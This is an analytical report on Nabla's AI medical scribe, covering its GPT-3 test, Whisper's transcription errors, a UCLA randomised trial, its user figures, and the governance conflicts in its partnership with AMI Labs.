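In 2022 Nabla changed direction and began offering the clinic's software to other providers. Its own app had served 25,000 women by then, according to Femtech Insider. The new customers included several women's clinics, the cancer care company Resilience and a provider of online primary care in nine African countries. The software handled messages and video visits, organised patient data, transcribed consultations and suggested updates to the medical file. LeBrun said he wanted to eventually use the data to "try to predict what will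 happen next with the patient".

Transcribing and summarising visits turned out to be the part doctors wanted most. In *Nabla*, an account of his time advising the company, Parkinson writes that there was little demand for a platform built around messages, and that he told Nabla to abandon it and work only on the scribe. He had built a similar platform at an earlier company, Sherpaa. LeBrun says that doctors outside Nabla heard about the tool and began asking for it in early 2023. Both accounts are probably true, though each man's role may have shaped what he remembers.

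Nabla launched the scribe, then called Copilot, in March 2023. It began as a Chrome extension that transcribed video visits and drafted summaries, prescriptions and follow-up letters. Twenty clinics in the United States and France were using an early version, according to *Digital health startup launches GPT-based Chrome extension to help clinicians with paperwork* in Becker's Hospital Review. A version for in-person visits was due within weeks.

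### Nabla's test of GPT-3

Copilot relied on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, which Nabla's staff had judged unfit for medical use in October 2020. GPT-3 was the largest language model anyone had described at the time, with 175 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. It could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples. In *Doctor GPT-3*, Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire tried it on six kinds of task, ranked roughly from least to most medically sensitive.

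| Task | What the testers tried | What GPT-3 did |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | Booking an appointment for a patient with a 6pm constraint | Proposed 7pm a few messages later |
| Insurance | Questions about a four-page table listing charges of $10 for an X-ray and $20 for an MRI scan | Found the X-ray charge but could not add up the charges for several exams |
| Mental health support | Conversations with imaginary patients | Endorsed suicide in one; suggested recycling as a way to relieve stress in another |
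| Documentation | Summarising and simplifying medical text | Oversimplified dangerously and had trouble linking causes to consequences |
| Medical questions | Questions about drug doses, prescriptions and scientific facts | Often gave wrong answers in fluent language, with no reference to check |
| Diagnosis | Descriptions of patients' symptoms | Ignored a girl's fever and mentioned a rash she did not have; missed a blood clot in the lungs in another case |

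*GPT-3 Is No MD* reports that in the blood clot case, GPT-3 suggested some stretches when the patient needed to go to an emergency room. Riera and colleagues worried most about fluent wrong answers, because a tired doctor might trust them for being well written.

They also varied the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. At a high temperature, GPT-3 gave two opposite answers to the same question. At zero it gave the same answer every time, but that answer was no more likely to be right.

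Riera and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 was nowhere near useful in real medical settings, and that several models trained for narrow tasks still did better than one very ambitious model. But they expected language models to improve quickly, and said that automatic summaries of consultations, among other things, might become possible. Nabla started selling a product that wrote such summaries two and a half years later.

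LeCun had read a draft, and he cited the test's results publicly when he argued that people expected too much of GPT-3, as The Next Web (2020) reported. But the test was fairly weak evidence. It consisted of a small number of selected conversations and didn't measure how often each mistake occurred, and OpenAI had already warned against using the model for diagnosis. GPT-3 is also long out of date, so its mistakes are a poor guide to what models can do now.

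Nabla reached a similar result with a French model, Cedille, in February 2022. Lewandowski (2022) reported in *Can large fine-tuned language models imitate doctors?* that Cedille's answers to medical questions sounded credible but were often wrong or unsafe. He thought the model might still be useful for summarising the questions.

That distinction shaped the scribe. A model answering a medical question has to supply the facts itself, but when it summarises a visit, the facts should already be in the transcript, and the doctor was in the room. LeBrun said in April 2023 that Nabla was training its software only to condense the conversation, without adding interpretation, according to MPR News' *Doctors are drowning in paperwork. Some companies claim AI can help* (2023). He said the result was right "99% of the time", but gave no measurements. The article attributes the recycling advice to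 ChatGPT, but the advice almost certainly came from the GPT-3 test, which Nabla ran two years before ChatGPT existed.

### How the assistant turns a visit into a note

Suppose a doctor tells a patient about the software and starts it on a phone or computer, which picks up the sound of the visit. The patient then says she stopped taking her blood pressure tablets last week because they made her dizzy.

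A speech model turns the sound into a transcript. Before building its own, Nabla compared several existing systems, including Google's, Deepgram's and OpenAI's free model Whisper. Its tests combined everyday sentences with short medical ones that employees dictated, according to Nabla's *How we built the best speech-to-text engine for medical encounters*. Nabla chose Whisper as its starting point and trained it further on medical visits.

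A language model then picks out the medically relevant parts of the transcript and drafts the note. The draft might include the sentence "Patient stopped antihypertensive medication one week ago due to dizziness."

The software then checks the draft. It splits each note into "atomic facts", or single claims, as Raison and Humeau explain in *How Nabla uses Whisper*. In this example, the claims are that the patient stopped the tablets, that she did so a week ago, and that dizziness was the reason. A language model compares each claim with the transcript and what is already known about the patient, and the software treats a claim as valid only if it finds definitive proof.

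This check should catch many claims that the drafting model made up. It is much less useful if the speech model made the mistake, because a false sentence in the transcript would then count as proof. It also can't catch omissions, because if the draft never mentioned the dizziness, there would be no claim about it to check.

The doctor reads the draft soon after the visit, corrects it and approves it. The note goes into the patient's electronic record only after that approval, through connections with Epic, Oracle and other record systems. The doctor can also report mistakes to Nabla, which uses the reports and the doctor's edits to monitor its software.

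The doctor's review is therefore the main protection against both kinds of error. But the software saves time only if reviewing a note is faster than writing one, so doctors have a reason to read quickly.

### Invented text in Whisper

In October 2024, the Associated Press (AP) reported that Whisper, the transcription model used in the first step, sometimes added words nobody had spoken (Burke and Schellmann, 2024). Whisper predicts each piece of a transcript from the sound and from the text it has already produced, so it can write something plausible where the sound carries little information. Researchers were not certain of the cause, but developers said the added words tended to appear during pauses, background noise or music.

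The journalists interviewed more than a dozen engineers and researchers. One had found invented text in eight of every ten public meeting transcripts he inspected. In a more systematic study, computer scientists found 187 inventions in more than 13,000 short, clear recordings, or about 1.4%. Allison Koenecke of Cornell University and Mona Sloane of the University of Virginia judged nearly 40% of the inventions they examined to be harmful or concerning. In one transcript, Whisper made up a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics".

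These results probably vary so widely because the recordings differed in length and quality. A long meeting offers many more chances for a mistake than a clip of a few seconds. Medical visits are also long, and often include pauses and background noise.

Nabla was the article's main medical example. Burke and Schellmann reported that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using its tool. They also reported that Nabla erased the original audio, which Raison said was for "data safety reasons," so nobody could compare a transcript with what people had actually said. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told them, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." They did not report any specific fabrication in a Nabla note, and one would have been hard to find without the audio.

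Nabla published two replies. In the first, Raison and Humeau wrote that the company had spent three years and $5 million gathering and labelling 7,000 hours of medical audio, which it used to train its own model from Whisper. They also described the check on individual claims and pointed out that the raw transcript did not go into the patient's record. Clinicians could let Nabla store the audio of a particular visit if their employer allowed it and the patient agreed. They argued that storing the audio of every visit by default would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved.

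The privacy argument is reasonable, since a leak of stored recordings of medical visits would be very damaging. The claim that users had never reported hallucination as a significant problem across nine million visits is less convincing, because doctors can report only the hallucinations they notice, and the most dangerous ones sound right.

In the second reply, dated 30 October 2024, Nabla (2024) reported that it had run its own speech model on the 187 recordings for which Whisper had invented text. Human reviewers compared the new transcripts with the correct ones in three separate passes and found no invented text.

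This is good evidence that Nabla had changed Whisper's behaviour, but it does not show how often Nabla's model invented text. Whisper had failed on all of these recordings, and another model might fail on different ones. A better test would have used all 13,000 recordings, or several thousand medical visits with the audio kept for comparison. Nabla also ran the test itself, though it said it was working to publish the code.

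The 2024 findings may not describe Nabla's current product, and the company does not appear to have published a newer test of its speech model. The best independent evidence on errors in Nabla's notes comes from a trial that began nine days after the AP article.

### The randomised trial

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner, Vangala and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that ran at UCLA Health in California from 4 November 2024 to 3 January 2025. It appeared in NEJM AI, a journal from the publisher of the New England Journal of Medicine. The researchers assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to three groups: one could use Nabla, one could use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, and one carried on as usual. They balanced the groups on how long physicians already spent on notes, how burned out they were and how many days a week they saw patients.

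The researchers mainly measured the time physicians spent writing each note, using computer records. In the Nabla group, this time fell by 9.5% relative to the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8% to 17.2%. In the DAX group, it fell by 1.7%, which could easily have been chance.

UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports the same result as time per note. The average fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds with Nabla, and from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds in the control group. Nabla therefore saved about 23 seconds more per note, or nearly eight minutes a day for a physician who sees 20 patients.

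Nabla had been advertising far larger savings. In June 2025 it wrote that it was helping clinicians cut documentation time by more than half (Nabla, 2025). Hospitalogy's *Nabla* (2025), a promotional profile, put the saving at two hours or more a day.

Part of the gap may be because the physicians seldom used the software. They turned on Nabla in only 29.5% of their visits, and DAX in 33.5%. If the average covers all their notes and the whole benefit came from visits with Nabla, it saved nearly 80 seconds on each of those visits. This estimate is rough, because physicians may have chosen the visits where they expected Nabla to help most, but even 80 seconds a visit would add up to far less than two hours a day.

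Nabla's advantage over DAX is less certain. An earlier version of the paper, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, compares the two directly and puts the difference at 7.8%, with an interval from 0.1% to 15.5%, so the true difference could be close to zero.

The researchers also used surveys to measure burnout, workload and exhaustion. The table gives Nabla's results relative to the control group.

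| Measure | Scale | Change with Nabla | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Z, covering burnout, stress and working conditions (higher is better) | 10 to 50 | +2.69 | +1.14 to +4.23 |
| Task load (lower is better) | 0 to 400 | −31.7 | −63.8 to +0.4 |
| Work exhaustion (lower is better) | 0 to 4 | −0.23 | −0.46 to +0.01 |

The improvement on the Mini-Z is fairly clear. The intervals for task load and exhaustion barely include zero, so the trial does not show whether Nabla alone reduced either. Combining the two scribe groups produced clearer improvements on both measures. A 2026 review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, lists Nabla's reduction in task load as statistically significant, which does not match the trial's published interval.

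Physicians reported that notes from both products "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies. On a five-point frequency scale, Nabla scored 2.8 and DAX 2.7. The most common errors were omissions and wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health, and there was one mild safety event. Invented content was not among the most common problems, which is somewhat reassuring after the AP investigation. However, checking the individual claims in a note will not catch omissions.

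The trial was short and took place at a single academic medical centre. The physicians joined through referrals and departmental emails, so they may have been keener on AI than their colleagues. They also knew whether they had a scribe, which could have influenced their answers about stress but matters less for the time measurements, which came from computer records.

Nabla's announcement of the results, *NEJM AI Trial Reports Efficiency Gains for Physicians* (2025), left out the inaccuracies and the safety event. It also gave 48,000 as the number of visits across the scribe and control groups, but that figure covers only the two scribe groups. UCLA Health gives about 72,000 for all three. In March 2026, Groll, Raison and LeBrun cited the trial in *AMI Raises $1.03B to Build World Models* (2026) as evidence of a lower cognitive load, without mentioning that this result was uncertain for Nabla's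 scribe.

Other research suggests that AI scribes normally save a modest amount of time. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* reports on a study of 8,581 clinicians at several institutions, in which those who adopted Abridge, Ambience or DAX spent about 16 minutes less on documentation per eight-hour day. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes a second randomised trial, in Wisconsin, that also found less burnout and less time spent on notes.

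The evidence suggests that a scribe makes note-writing somewhat quicker and perhaps less tiring, but it doesn't show that a scribe nearly eliminates the work. A hospital might still find one worth buying for these benefits, particularly if it helps keep doctors from leaving.

### Funding, users and competitors

Nabla has raised $120 million in total. After raising money for the women's clinic, it raised another $24 million in January 2024, in a round led by Cathay Innovation (2024) that later grew to $30 million. HV Capital led a $70 million round in June 2025, joined by Highland Europe, DST Global and existing investors. The 2024 round reportedly valued Nabla at $180 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Clinical AI startup Nabla to focus on agentic automation* (2025). The company did not disclose a valuation for the 2025 round.

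The number of users grew quickly over the same period. All the figures below come from Nabla, directly or through its investors and press coverage. The last column divides the yearly visits by the number of clinicians.

| Date | Healthcare organisations | Clinicians | Visits a year | Visits per clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Not given | 20,000+ | 3 million | 150 |
| February 2025 | 100+ | 50,000+ | 10 million+ | 200 |
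| June 2025 | 130+ | 85,000 | 20 million | 235 |
| July 2026 | 190+ | 100,000 | 40 million | 400 |

The figure of 85,000 clinicians sometimes given for early 2026 therefore dates from June 2025. After that, the number of clinicians grew more slowly but visits doubled, so the average clinician was using the product much more. Even in July 2026, the average of 400 visits a year per clinician came to fewer than two per working day. Many of the 100,000 clinicians probably use Nabla only occasionally.

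The company's counts are not always consistent either. Within days of the AP article, which gave 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems, Nabla was claiming more than 45,000 clinicians and 85 organisations. The journalists may have had older numbers. In June 2025 Nabla said its revenue had grown fivefold in six months but did not give the amount, so the growth could have started from a small base.

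Doctors could use Nabla's product for free from its website, without waiting for their hospital to sign a contract, much as programmers had been able to start using Wit.ai. Nabla also supplied the technology to health-record companies such as NextGen and Greenway, which offered it under their own names.

Nabla, LeBrun's third company, competes with the startups Abridge and Ambience as well as with Microsoft and other large companies. Microsoft acquired its competing product, DAX, when it bought Nuance, which had earlier bought LeBrun's first company. Epic also competes with Nabla, but Nabla needs its cooperation because notes are far less useful if they do not reach the hospital's record system.

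Abridge appears to be considerably larger than Nabla. It reports that more than 300 health systems use its product for over 100 million conversations a year, two and a half times Nabla's figure for July 2026. Investors valued it at $5.3 billion in mid-2025, when it had half as many customers, according to Fortune's *Abridge CEO Shiv Rao on raising $300 million, a prospective IPO* (2025). One customer, Kaiser, accounted for 26,000 clinicians.

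Many companies were selling similar notes, so Nabla had a strong reason to offer more. "Our vision of what we do has evolved quickly," LeBrun said in an interview for Fierce Healthcare's *Nabla banks $70M series C to build out agentic AI*. The company planned software that would suggest billing codes, start orders for tests or treatment and carry out commands in the patient's record.

This would take Nabla beyond the limits LeBrun set in 2023, when the software was meant only to condense what people had said. Starting an order requires some judgement about what should happen next, and the transcript may not contain the answer. Nabla could still ask a doctor to approve every action, but that would leave doctors with much of the work. In 2024 it told the AP that its requirement for clinicians to review notes "could change".

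By December 2025, Nabla was listing weaknesses of language models besides hallucination, including reasoning that varies between attempts and difficulty with continuous signals such as vital signs. Its staff had seen this inconsistency in the GPT-3 test and could remove it by lowering the model's temperature setting, so consistency alone would not make an automated medical order safe.

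## The Nabla–AMI agreement, LeBrun's two posts and the conflicts they create

Nabla hoped AMI would supply some of what language models lacked. In December 2025, it announced LeBrun's move and an "exclusive strategic partnership" that would give it first access to AMI's world models. LeBrun now runs AMI and still has a large say in which technology Nabla uses, so the terms of the partnership and who approved them matter.

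### What the companies agreed

Nabla has published an outline of the agreement but not the contract.

| Subject | What Nabla has announced | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | The partnership is "exclusive" | Which company it binds, in which field and for how long |
| Access | Nabla gets AMI's world models first | How far ahead of others, and whether it gets finished models, code or only research results |
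| LeBrun's move | Nabla's board supported it | Whether the board also voted on the partnership, and who took part |
| Payment | Nothing | Any fees, royalties or shares, in either direction |
| Data | Nothing | Whether AMI may train its models on material from Nabla |

"Exclusive" may mean that AMI promised not to supply any other healthcare company, or only not to supply other makers of clinical assistants. It may also mean that Nabla promised not to use another laboratory's world models. A narrow promise by AMI seems more likely, because AMI lists healthcare among the fields it wants to work in and would give up a lot by reserving all of it for one fairly small company. The phrase "first access" also suggests some limit, because being first means little if nobody else can get access later. The two terms fit together best if Nabla has a head start of some months or years, or if it is the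 only partner in a narrow field and companies elsewhere in medicine can get access later.

Nabla's wording has become slightly weaker. In December Nabla wrote of "first access", which LeBrun called "privileged". In March 2026 Groll and colleagues wrote in a single post both that Nabla "will gain first access" and that it "has early access". By July Nabla was describing only "early access" to AMI's research, including its world models. First access would put Nabla ahead of every other company, whereas several companies can have early access. This may just be loose writing, since press releases are not contracts. But a hospital choosing Nabla partly because of AMI would do well to ask which kind of access Nabla has.

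Nearly all the public detail about the partnership comes from Nabla. AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026), the notice AMI published with its funding, names more than two dozen investors but does not mention Nabla. But there is no real doubt that the partnership exists. LeCun praised Nabla in the December release as the "ideal partner", and in March TechCrunch's *Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1.03 billion to build world models* described the partnership as AMI's first.

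In January TechCrunch had presented the deal as an exchange, in which Nabla's board supported LeBrun's move in return for the access. Nabla announced the two together but did not say that one was given in exchange for the other. TechCrunch's version is plausible because, although a board can rarely make a chief executive stay, LeBrun was keeping two posts at Nabla and needed its goodwill for that. If he was going to leave anyway, Nabla was better off with early access to AMI's work and some of his time than with nothing. How much better off depends on whether AMI's research produces anything Nabla can use, which nobody could have known in December 2025.

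AMI had been a legal company for three days, so the two sides must have done most of their negotiating before it existed. LeBrun was then Nabla's chief executive and was about to become AMI's. LeCun, the obvious person to speak for AMI, was an investor in Nabla and one of its advisers. Other people may well have handled the details, but neither company has named them.

Nabla doesn't seem to have received shares in AMI, at least not as an ordinary investor. It is not among the 71 entries for AMI's investors in French Tech Journal's *Investor & Team Explorer*. The list may be incomplete, and it would not show whether AMI owns part of Nabla.

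The silence about data is more important, because Nabla's software handles 40 million visits a year and records of them would be very valuable to a company developing medical AI. Nabla cannot simply pass them on, because European and US privacy laws protect medical information and hospitals normally restrict how suppliers use it. According to Nabla's *Legal notice*, its application runs on Google Cloud servers that hold the French certification for hosting health data. AMI would probably also need certified hosting to store French patients' records. But the partnership could work without transferring records if Nabla tested AMI's models on its own systems and sent back only the results.

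### Nabla's new chief executive and LeBrun's titles

After LeBrun's move, Groll ran Nabla's daily operations as chief operating officer, and Nabla did not announce her as interim chief executive. In December Nabla wrote that its board would complete the search for a permanent chief executive, which implies that the search had already begun, and it took another seven months. Nabla called the transition "planned". LeBrun's departure may have been planned, but the board evidently had no successor ready.

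Brian Manning took over on 21 July 2026, a spokesperson told Healthcare Dive. His background is in sales. At Zocdoc, a service for finding doctors, he helped set up the team that sold to large organisations. He then joined PatientPing, a care coordination company, as an early employee. Bamboo Health bought PatientPing in 2021, and Manning became Bamboo's president and chief revenue officer. Nabla credits him with helping Bamboo reach more than $140 million in annual recurring revenue and 300 employees.

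Nabla probably needed someone like him. Manning said in an interview with Nabla that the company had focused for many years on its product rather than on maximizing revenue. He considered this an advantage, but Nabla's competitors include Microsoft and Epic, which already have sales staff in most large American hospitals.

Manning's arrival does less to separate Nabla from AMI, because LeBrun still leads Nabla's AI strategy, model development and product vision. If Nabla had to choose in two years between a world model from AMI and one from Google DeepMind, LeBrun would have more say than any other Nabla officer while also being chief executive of one of the two suppliers. Manning could object, but he answers to a board that LeBrun chairs, and he has spent his career in sales rather than AI research. Martin Raison, the chief technology officer, would be better able to compare the two models,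 but he has worked with LeBrun since Wit.ai, so he may find it hard to recommend against AMI's model.

LeBrun's change of title from chief AI scientist to chief AI officer may mean very little, because Nabla may use the two titles interchangeably. The team page that calls him chief AI scientist also lists Manning as chief executive, so it is no older than Manning's appointment. Still, a chief scientist can be mainly an adviser, while a chief AI officer usually has staff and a budget, and "model development" sounds like a job with both.

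LeBrun's executive role as Nabla's chairman matters more to the conflict, because an executive chairman helps make the decisions that his board then reviews. A non-executive chairman could supervise Nabla's management from outside and leave the room when AMI came up.

HIT Consultant's *Nabla Names Former Bamboo Health Executive Brian Manning as CEO* (2026) reported that LeBrun would now focus "exclusively" on Nabla's technology and, in the next sentence, that he also ran AMI. "Exclusively" probably meant that his work at Nabla would now cover only AI. Neither company has published how he divides his time between them. AMI has offices on three continents and more than $1 billion to spend, so it presumably takes most of his time.

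### Who has an interest in both companies

LeBrun is not the only person with ties to both companies. The table lists the main overlaps.

| Person or firm | At Nabla | At AMI |
|---|---|---|
| Alex LeBrun | Co-founder, executive chairman and head of AI | Co-founder and chief executive |
| Yann LeCun | Founding investor and long-time adviser | Founder and executive chairman |
| Cathay Innovation | Led the January 2024 funding round | Co-led the March 2026 round |
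| HV Capital | Led the June 2025 round | Co-led the March 2026 round |
| Julien Codorniou | Invested at the earliest stage | Invested personally and through his firm, 20VC |

Codorniou, who previously worked at Microsoft France and Facebook, met LeBrun about 20 years ago, according to French Tech Journal. Some of these overlaps, including his, arise because investors often back a founder they know more than once, and there is nothing improper about that.

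Nabla still listed LeCun among its investors in December 2025. The size of his stake is not public, and each funding round after he invested would have reduced his percentage unless he bought more shares. LeBrun, as a co-founder, probably owns considerably more of Nabla than LeCun does.

Someone who owns part of both companies is financially neutral between them only if they own the same percentage of each. Suppose a change to the contract moves €10 million of value from AMI to Nabla. An investor with 8% of Nabla and 2% of AMI gains €800,000 on the first holding and loses €200,000 on the second, for a net gain of €600,000. With the percentages reversed, the investor would lose €600,000.

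The people in the table may therefore want different things from the partnership. HV Capital led a $70 million round at Nabla, but was one of five investors leading a much larger round at AMI, a far more valuable company. HV Capital and Cathay Innovation each probably own a bigger fraction of Nabla than of AMI. If so, both would gain, on paper, from terms that favoured Nabla. LeCun would almost certainly benefit more from terms that favoured AMI, because he founded AMI and was only an early investor in Nabla. LeBrun could benefit more from terms favouring either company.

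A few investors appear to have a stake in only one of the companies. Highland Europe and DST Global joined Nabla's 2025 round, and neither is on French Tech Journal's list of AMI's investors. Greycroft co-led AMI's round, and its Dana Settle sits on AMI's board, but Nabla doesn't name the firm among its backers. These investors would be the natural people to judge whether the agreement is fair to their company.

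### How companies handle such conflicts, and what French law requires

Companies that share directors, executives or owners have a fairly standard way to handle agreements with each other, known as related-party deals. The person with interests in both companies discloses them to both boards, then stays out of the negotiation and the vote, but may answer factual questions beforehand. Directors or shareholders with no stake in the other company decide, ideally after checking what an unrelated company would have paid or accepted.

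Tesla's board skipped some of this when the company bought SolarCity, a solar panel company, in 2016. Elon Musk ran Tesla and was SolarCity's chairman and largest shareholder. Some Tesla shareholders sued him, and in 2022 a Delaware judge ruled in his favour because the price was fair. But the judge also found that Musk had been too involved in the deal, and that Tesla's board could have avoided the problem by leaving the deal to independent directors. The case took more than six years, including the appeal.

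American law probably would not apply to a similar dispute about LeBrun's duties, because Nabla and AMI both have French companies at their centre. Nabla Technologies, which publishes Nabla's website, and AMI are both simplified joint-stock companies (SAS) based in Paris, with the numbers 838 878 155 and 994 675 254 respectively on the city's companies register. Jones Day's *Advanced Machine Intelligence raises record $1.03 billion financing round* (2026), a notice from the law firm that advised AMI on its formation, calls AMI "a French startup". Nabla issues its press releases from New York and may also have an American company, which could be the one that signed with AMI. The contract could also choose another country's law for disputes between the two companies, but French law would normally govern what LeBrun owes to each French company as one of its officers.

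That law is less strict for an SAS than for a *société anonyme* (SA), the form that most large listed French companies use. An SA's board must normally approve in advance any contract with a company that shares one of its executives or directors, and that person cannot vote on it.

When an SAS makes a contract with its president, another officer, or a shareholder with more than 10% of the votes, article L. 227-10 of the French Commercial Code requires only that the shareholders receive a report and vote on it, usually after the contract is made. The auditor writes the report, or the president does if there is no auditor. If the shareholders reject a contract, it stays in force, but the people responsible may have to compensate the company for any harm. Routine contracts on normal terms are exempt.

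The partnership may not fall under this article, which applies to contracts that an officer makes with the company directly or through an intermediary. Unlike the rule for an SA, the article does not expressly mention contracts between two companies that share an officer. A court might treat AMI as LeBrun's intermediary if he controlled it, but he appears to share control with LeCun and the other founders.

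The companies' private rules may give their shareholders more protection. An SAS can set stricter requirements in its articles of association, and professional investors often insist on a right to approve deals with related parties. HV Capital probably obtained such a right when it invested in Nabla, but Nabla's shareholder agreement is not public.

LeBrun's legal office at Nabla is also uncertain. Older details on the company data site Businesscoot list him as *président* of the French company, with Groll and Raison as *directeurs généraux*. The *président* of an SAS can sign contracts on its behalf, but the word can also mean the chairman of a board, so the English title "executive chairman" doesn't show whether LeBrun still holds the legal office or Manning took it over. If LeBrun is still *président* of Nabla and has similar powers at AMI, he could in principle sign for both companies.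 Having someone else sign for at least one of them would be sensible, and Nabla and AMI may well have done so.

French criminal law punishes much more serious conduct, in which an officer knowingly and in bad faith uses a company's assets against its interests to favour another company in which he has a stake. No one appears to have publicly accused LeBrun or LeCun of this, or of any other misconduct over the partnership.

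### If a rival asked AMI for the same technology

If AMI builds a working world model for medicine, a competitor of Nabla might offer to pay for it. AMI couldn't accept without Nabla's permission if the exclusivity in their contract covers clinical assistants and is still in force. Nabla would then have to decide what its permission was worth, and LeBrun would have a conflict of interest in that decision too.

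If the contract allows the sale, AMI has to decide whether to make it. For example, the rival's business might be worth €20 million to AMI and cost Nabla €10 million in lost customers, so the sale would make the two companies €10 million better off in total. An investor with 2% of AMI and nothing in Nabla would gain €400,000. An investor who also held 8% of Nabla would lose €800,000 on that stake, for a net loss of €400,000, and would prefer AMI to refuse.

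If AMI said yes, the rival and the doctors who use its product would benefit. AMI would get the money and an unrelated customer, which would be much better evidence that its technology is good than Nabla's adoption of it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Nabla adopts the technology because it is good or because LeBrun is both in charge of AI at Nabla and chief executive of AMI.

A refusal would mainly help Nabla and its large shareholders, but AMI might also have good reasons of its own. It is a research company with a small staff, and supporting two medical customers could take people away from other work. The rival might also want a custom system that would be useless to anyone else. A refusal would not by itself show that LeBrun had favoured Nabla, but people would suspect it if he had made the decision.

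LeBrun should therefore not decide. LeCun probably shouldn't either if he still owns Nabla shares, although his larger interest is in AMI. Anyone on AMI's board from Cathay Innovation or HV Capital would have a similar conflict. Settle appears to have no such tie. Laurent Solly, AMI's chief operating officer, could negotiate with the rival and report to her and any other independent directors. Only LeCun and his colleagues would know how much work the sale would involve, so they could still advise the directors on that.

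This would be awkward, since it would exclude both the chief executive and the chairman from a potentially important sale. But boards do this fairly often, and one decision a year would hardly disrupt AMI.

Protecting the rival's secrets is harder. The rival would have to tell AMI what it planned to build, where its present software failed and perhaps what its customers paid, to find out whether AMI's model suited its product. LeBrun is responsible for Nabla's product vision and could not forget this information in Nabla meetings. AMI could keep it from him by giving the rival a separate team that reported to Solly. But a chief executive can normally see everything in his company, so a cautious rival might not trust the arrangement.

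Competitors such as Abridge or Microsoft may therefore go to another laboratory because of LeBrun's two posts. AMI would then lose the business even though nobody had made a biased decision.

### Should LeBrun hold both posts?

The best argument for the arrangement is that Nabla is a very useful first partner for AMI. LeBrun knows from experience where language models fail in a clinic, and Nabla can test an early, unreliable model, which an ordinary customer would not want to do. Groll and colleagues also point to the continuous feedback Nabla gets from doctors and nurses. If the agreement lets Nabla share that feedback, AMI's researchers could learn which predictions would help. Two unrelated companies could work together like this, but they would probably negotiate for much longer and be more guarded about their problems.

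LeBrun also has strong reasons to want both companies to do well. If AMI gave Nabla bad technology, it would damage a company he founded and embarrass the one he runs. The December announcement disclosed both of his posts, so AMI's investors knew about them and the exclusive partnership before they invested in March 2026. They could have asked for protection or a lower price.

Nabla's shareholders had less warning. HV Capital, Highland Europe and DST Global invested in June 2025, when LeBrun ran the company full time, and six months later he was leaving. HV Capital then co-led AMI's funding round, so it was probably not very unhappy with him. Gains on its AMI shares could also offset part of any loss at Nabla. Highland Europe and DST Global do not seem to hold AMI shares, so their opinion of the deal would be more informative, but neither appears to have given one publicly.

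The support of Nabla's board is somewhat reassuring, because directors with a duty to Nabla considered LeBrun's move and accepted it. But Nabla has not disclosed whether they compared the partnership with alternatives, or whether LeBrun took part in the discussion. Manning's statement that Nabla "will benefit greatly" from AMI's work is less reassuring, because he was new to the job, was speaking to his own company's blog, and could hardly have expressed doubts about his chairman's other company.

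Nabla may have more to lose from favouring AMI than AMI has from favouring Nabla, although people usually worry about the second. Nabla's competitors are adding features now, with whatever models are available, while AMI is still doing research. At some point Nabla may do better to buy a model from someone else than to wait. LeBrun has staked the next part of his career on AMI's approach, and he could honestly advise Nabla to wait and turn out to be wrong.

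Nabla could reduce this risk without asking LeBrun to give up either post. Manning and Raison could decide which outside models to use, subject to final approval by directors who have no stake in AMI, and LeBrun could give his opinion like any other expert. Nabla may already work this way. If it does, it would be worth saying so publicly, because hospitals that buy its software also depend on which models it uses.

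## What world models would have to do for Nabla

In its December 2025 announcement, Nabla said it expected world models to make deterministic, auditable decisions, answer "what-if" questions by simulation, handle continuous medical signals such as vital signs, and offer a credible route to regulatory approval for systems that act on their own. It also hoped to be the first company to bring "FDA-certifiable" agentic AI to healthcare, meaning AI that could satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration.

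Groll and colleagues repeated the four claims in March 2026, but left out "certifiable" and wrote only that Nabla would "help bring" such systems to healthcare. Nabla describes world models as a complement to LLMs, which it does not plan to give up. For example, an LLM might turn a conversation into structured information, and a world model might then work out what to do about it.

### LeBrun and LeCun's case

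LeBrun and LeCun made their case to doctors in early 2026, in an interview at Nabla's Accelerate conference. The interviewer was Graham Walker, an emergency physician and co-founder of Offcall, an online community for doctors. According to *What Is a World Model?* in Offcall's newsletter, On/Offcall, they talked about the weaknesses of LLMs in fields that need precision, and about AI that supports a doctor's judgement without replacing it. They also discussed which specialties world models might disrupt, which is somewhat at odds with that reassurance.

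LeCun gave the technical argument in a lecture at Brown University that April. His slides, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), describe an LLM agent as going straight from a situation to an action, with no way to predict the effect. AMI's systems are supposed to predict the effect before acting. On this view, an LLM may order a test because doctors in similar records ordered it, without working out what the test would change.

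LeBrun made a more practical argument in the January 2026 Forbes article *Why Yann LeCun's Startup Advanced Machine Intelligence Is Targeting Healthcare*. He said LLMs were good for transcribing visits, answering clinicians' questions and finding patterns in X-rays. He thought they were too inaccurate to be safe for other clinical uses, especially without human supervision. He estimated that the suitable uses made up "just 1% or 5% of the problems" in healthcare, but did not explain how he reached that estimate.

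### How a JEPA planner chooses an action

A JEPA planner uses an encoder E to turn an observation o, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called the state: z = E(o). A predictor F estimates the next state from the present state and a possible action a: ẑ = F(z, a). The planner then picks the action whose predicted state has the smallest squared distance from the goal g, ‖ẑ − g‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers.

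Suppose a warehouse cart has to reach a charging point at (0, 0) and can choose among three actions, A, B and C. The predictor correctly predicts the results of B and C, but it has no information about a wet patch that will make the cart skid if it chooses A.

| Action | Predicted position | Predicted squared distance | Actual position | Actual squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 2 | (3, 1) | 10 |
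| B | (0, 2) | 4 | (0, 2) | 4 |
| C | (2, 0) | 4 | (2, 0) | 4 |

The planner picks A because 2 is less than 4. Given the same information, it will pick A every time, even though A is the worst of the three choices.

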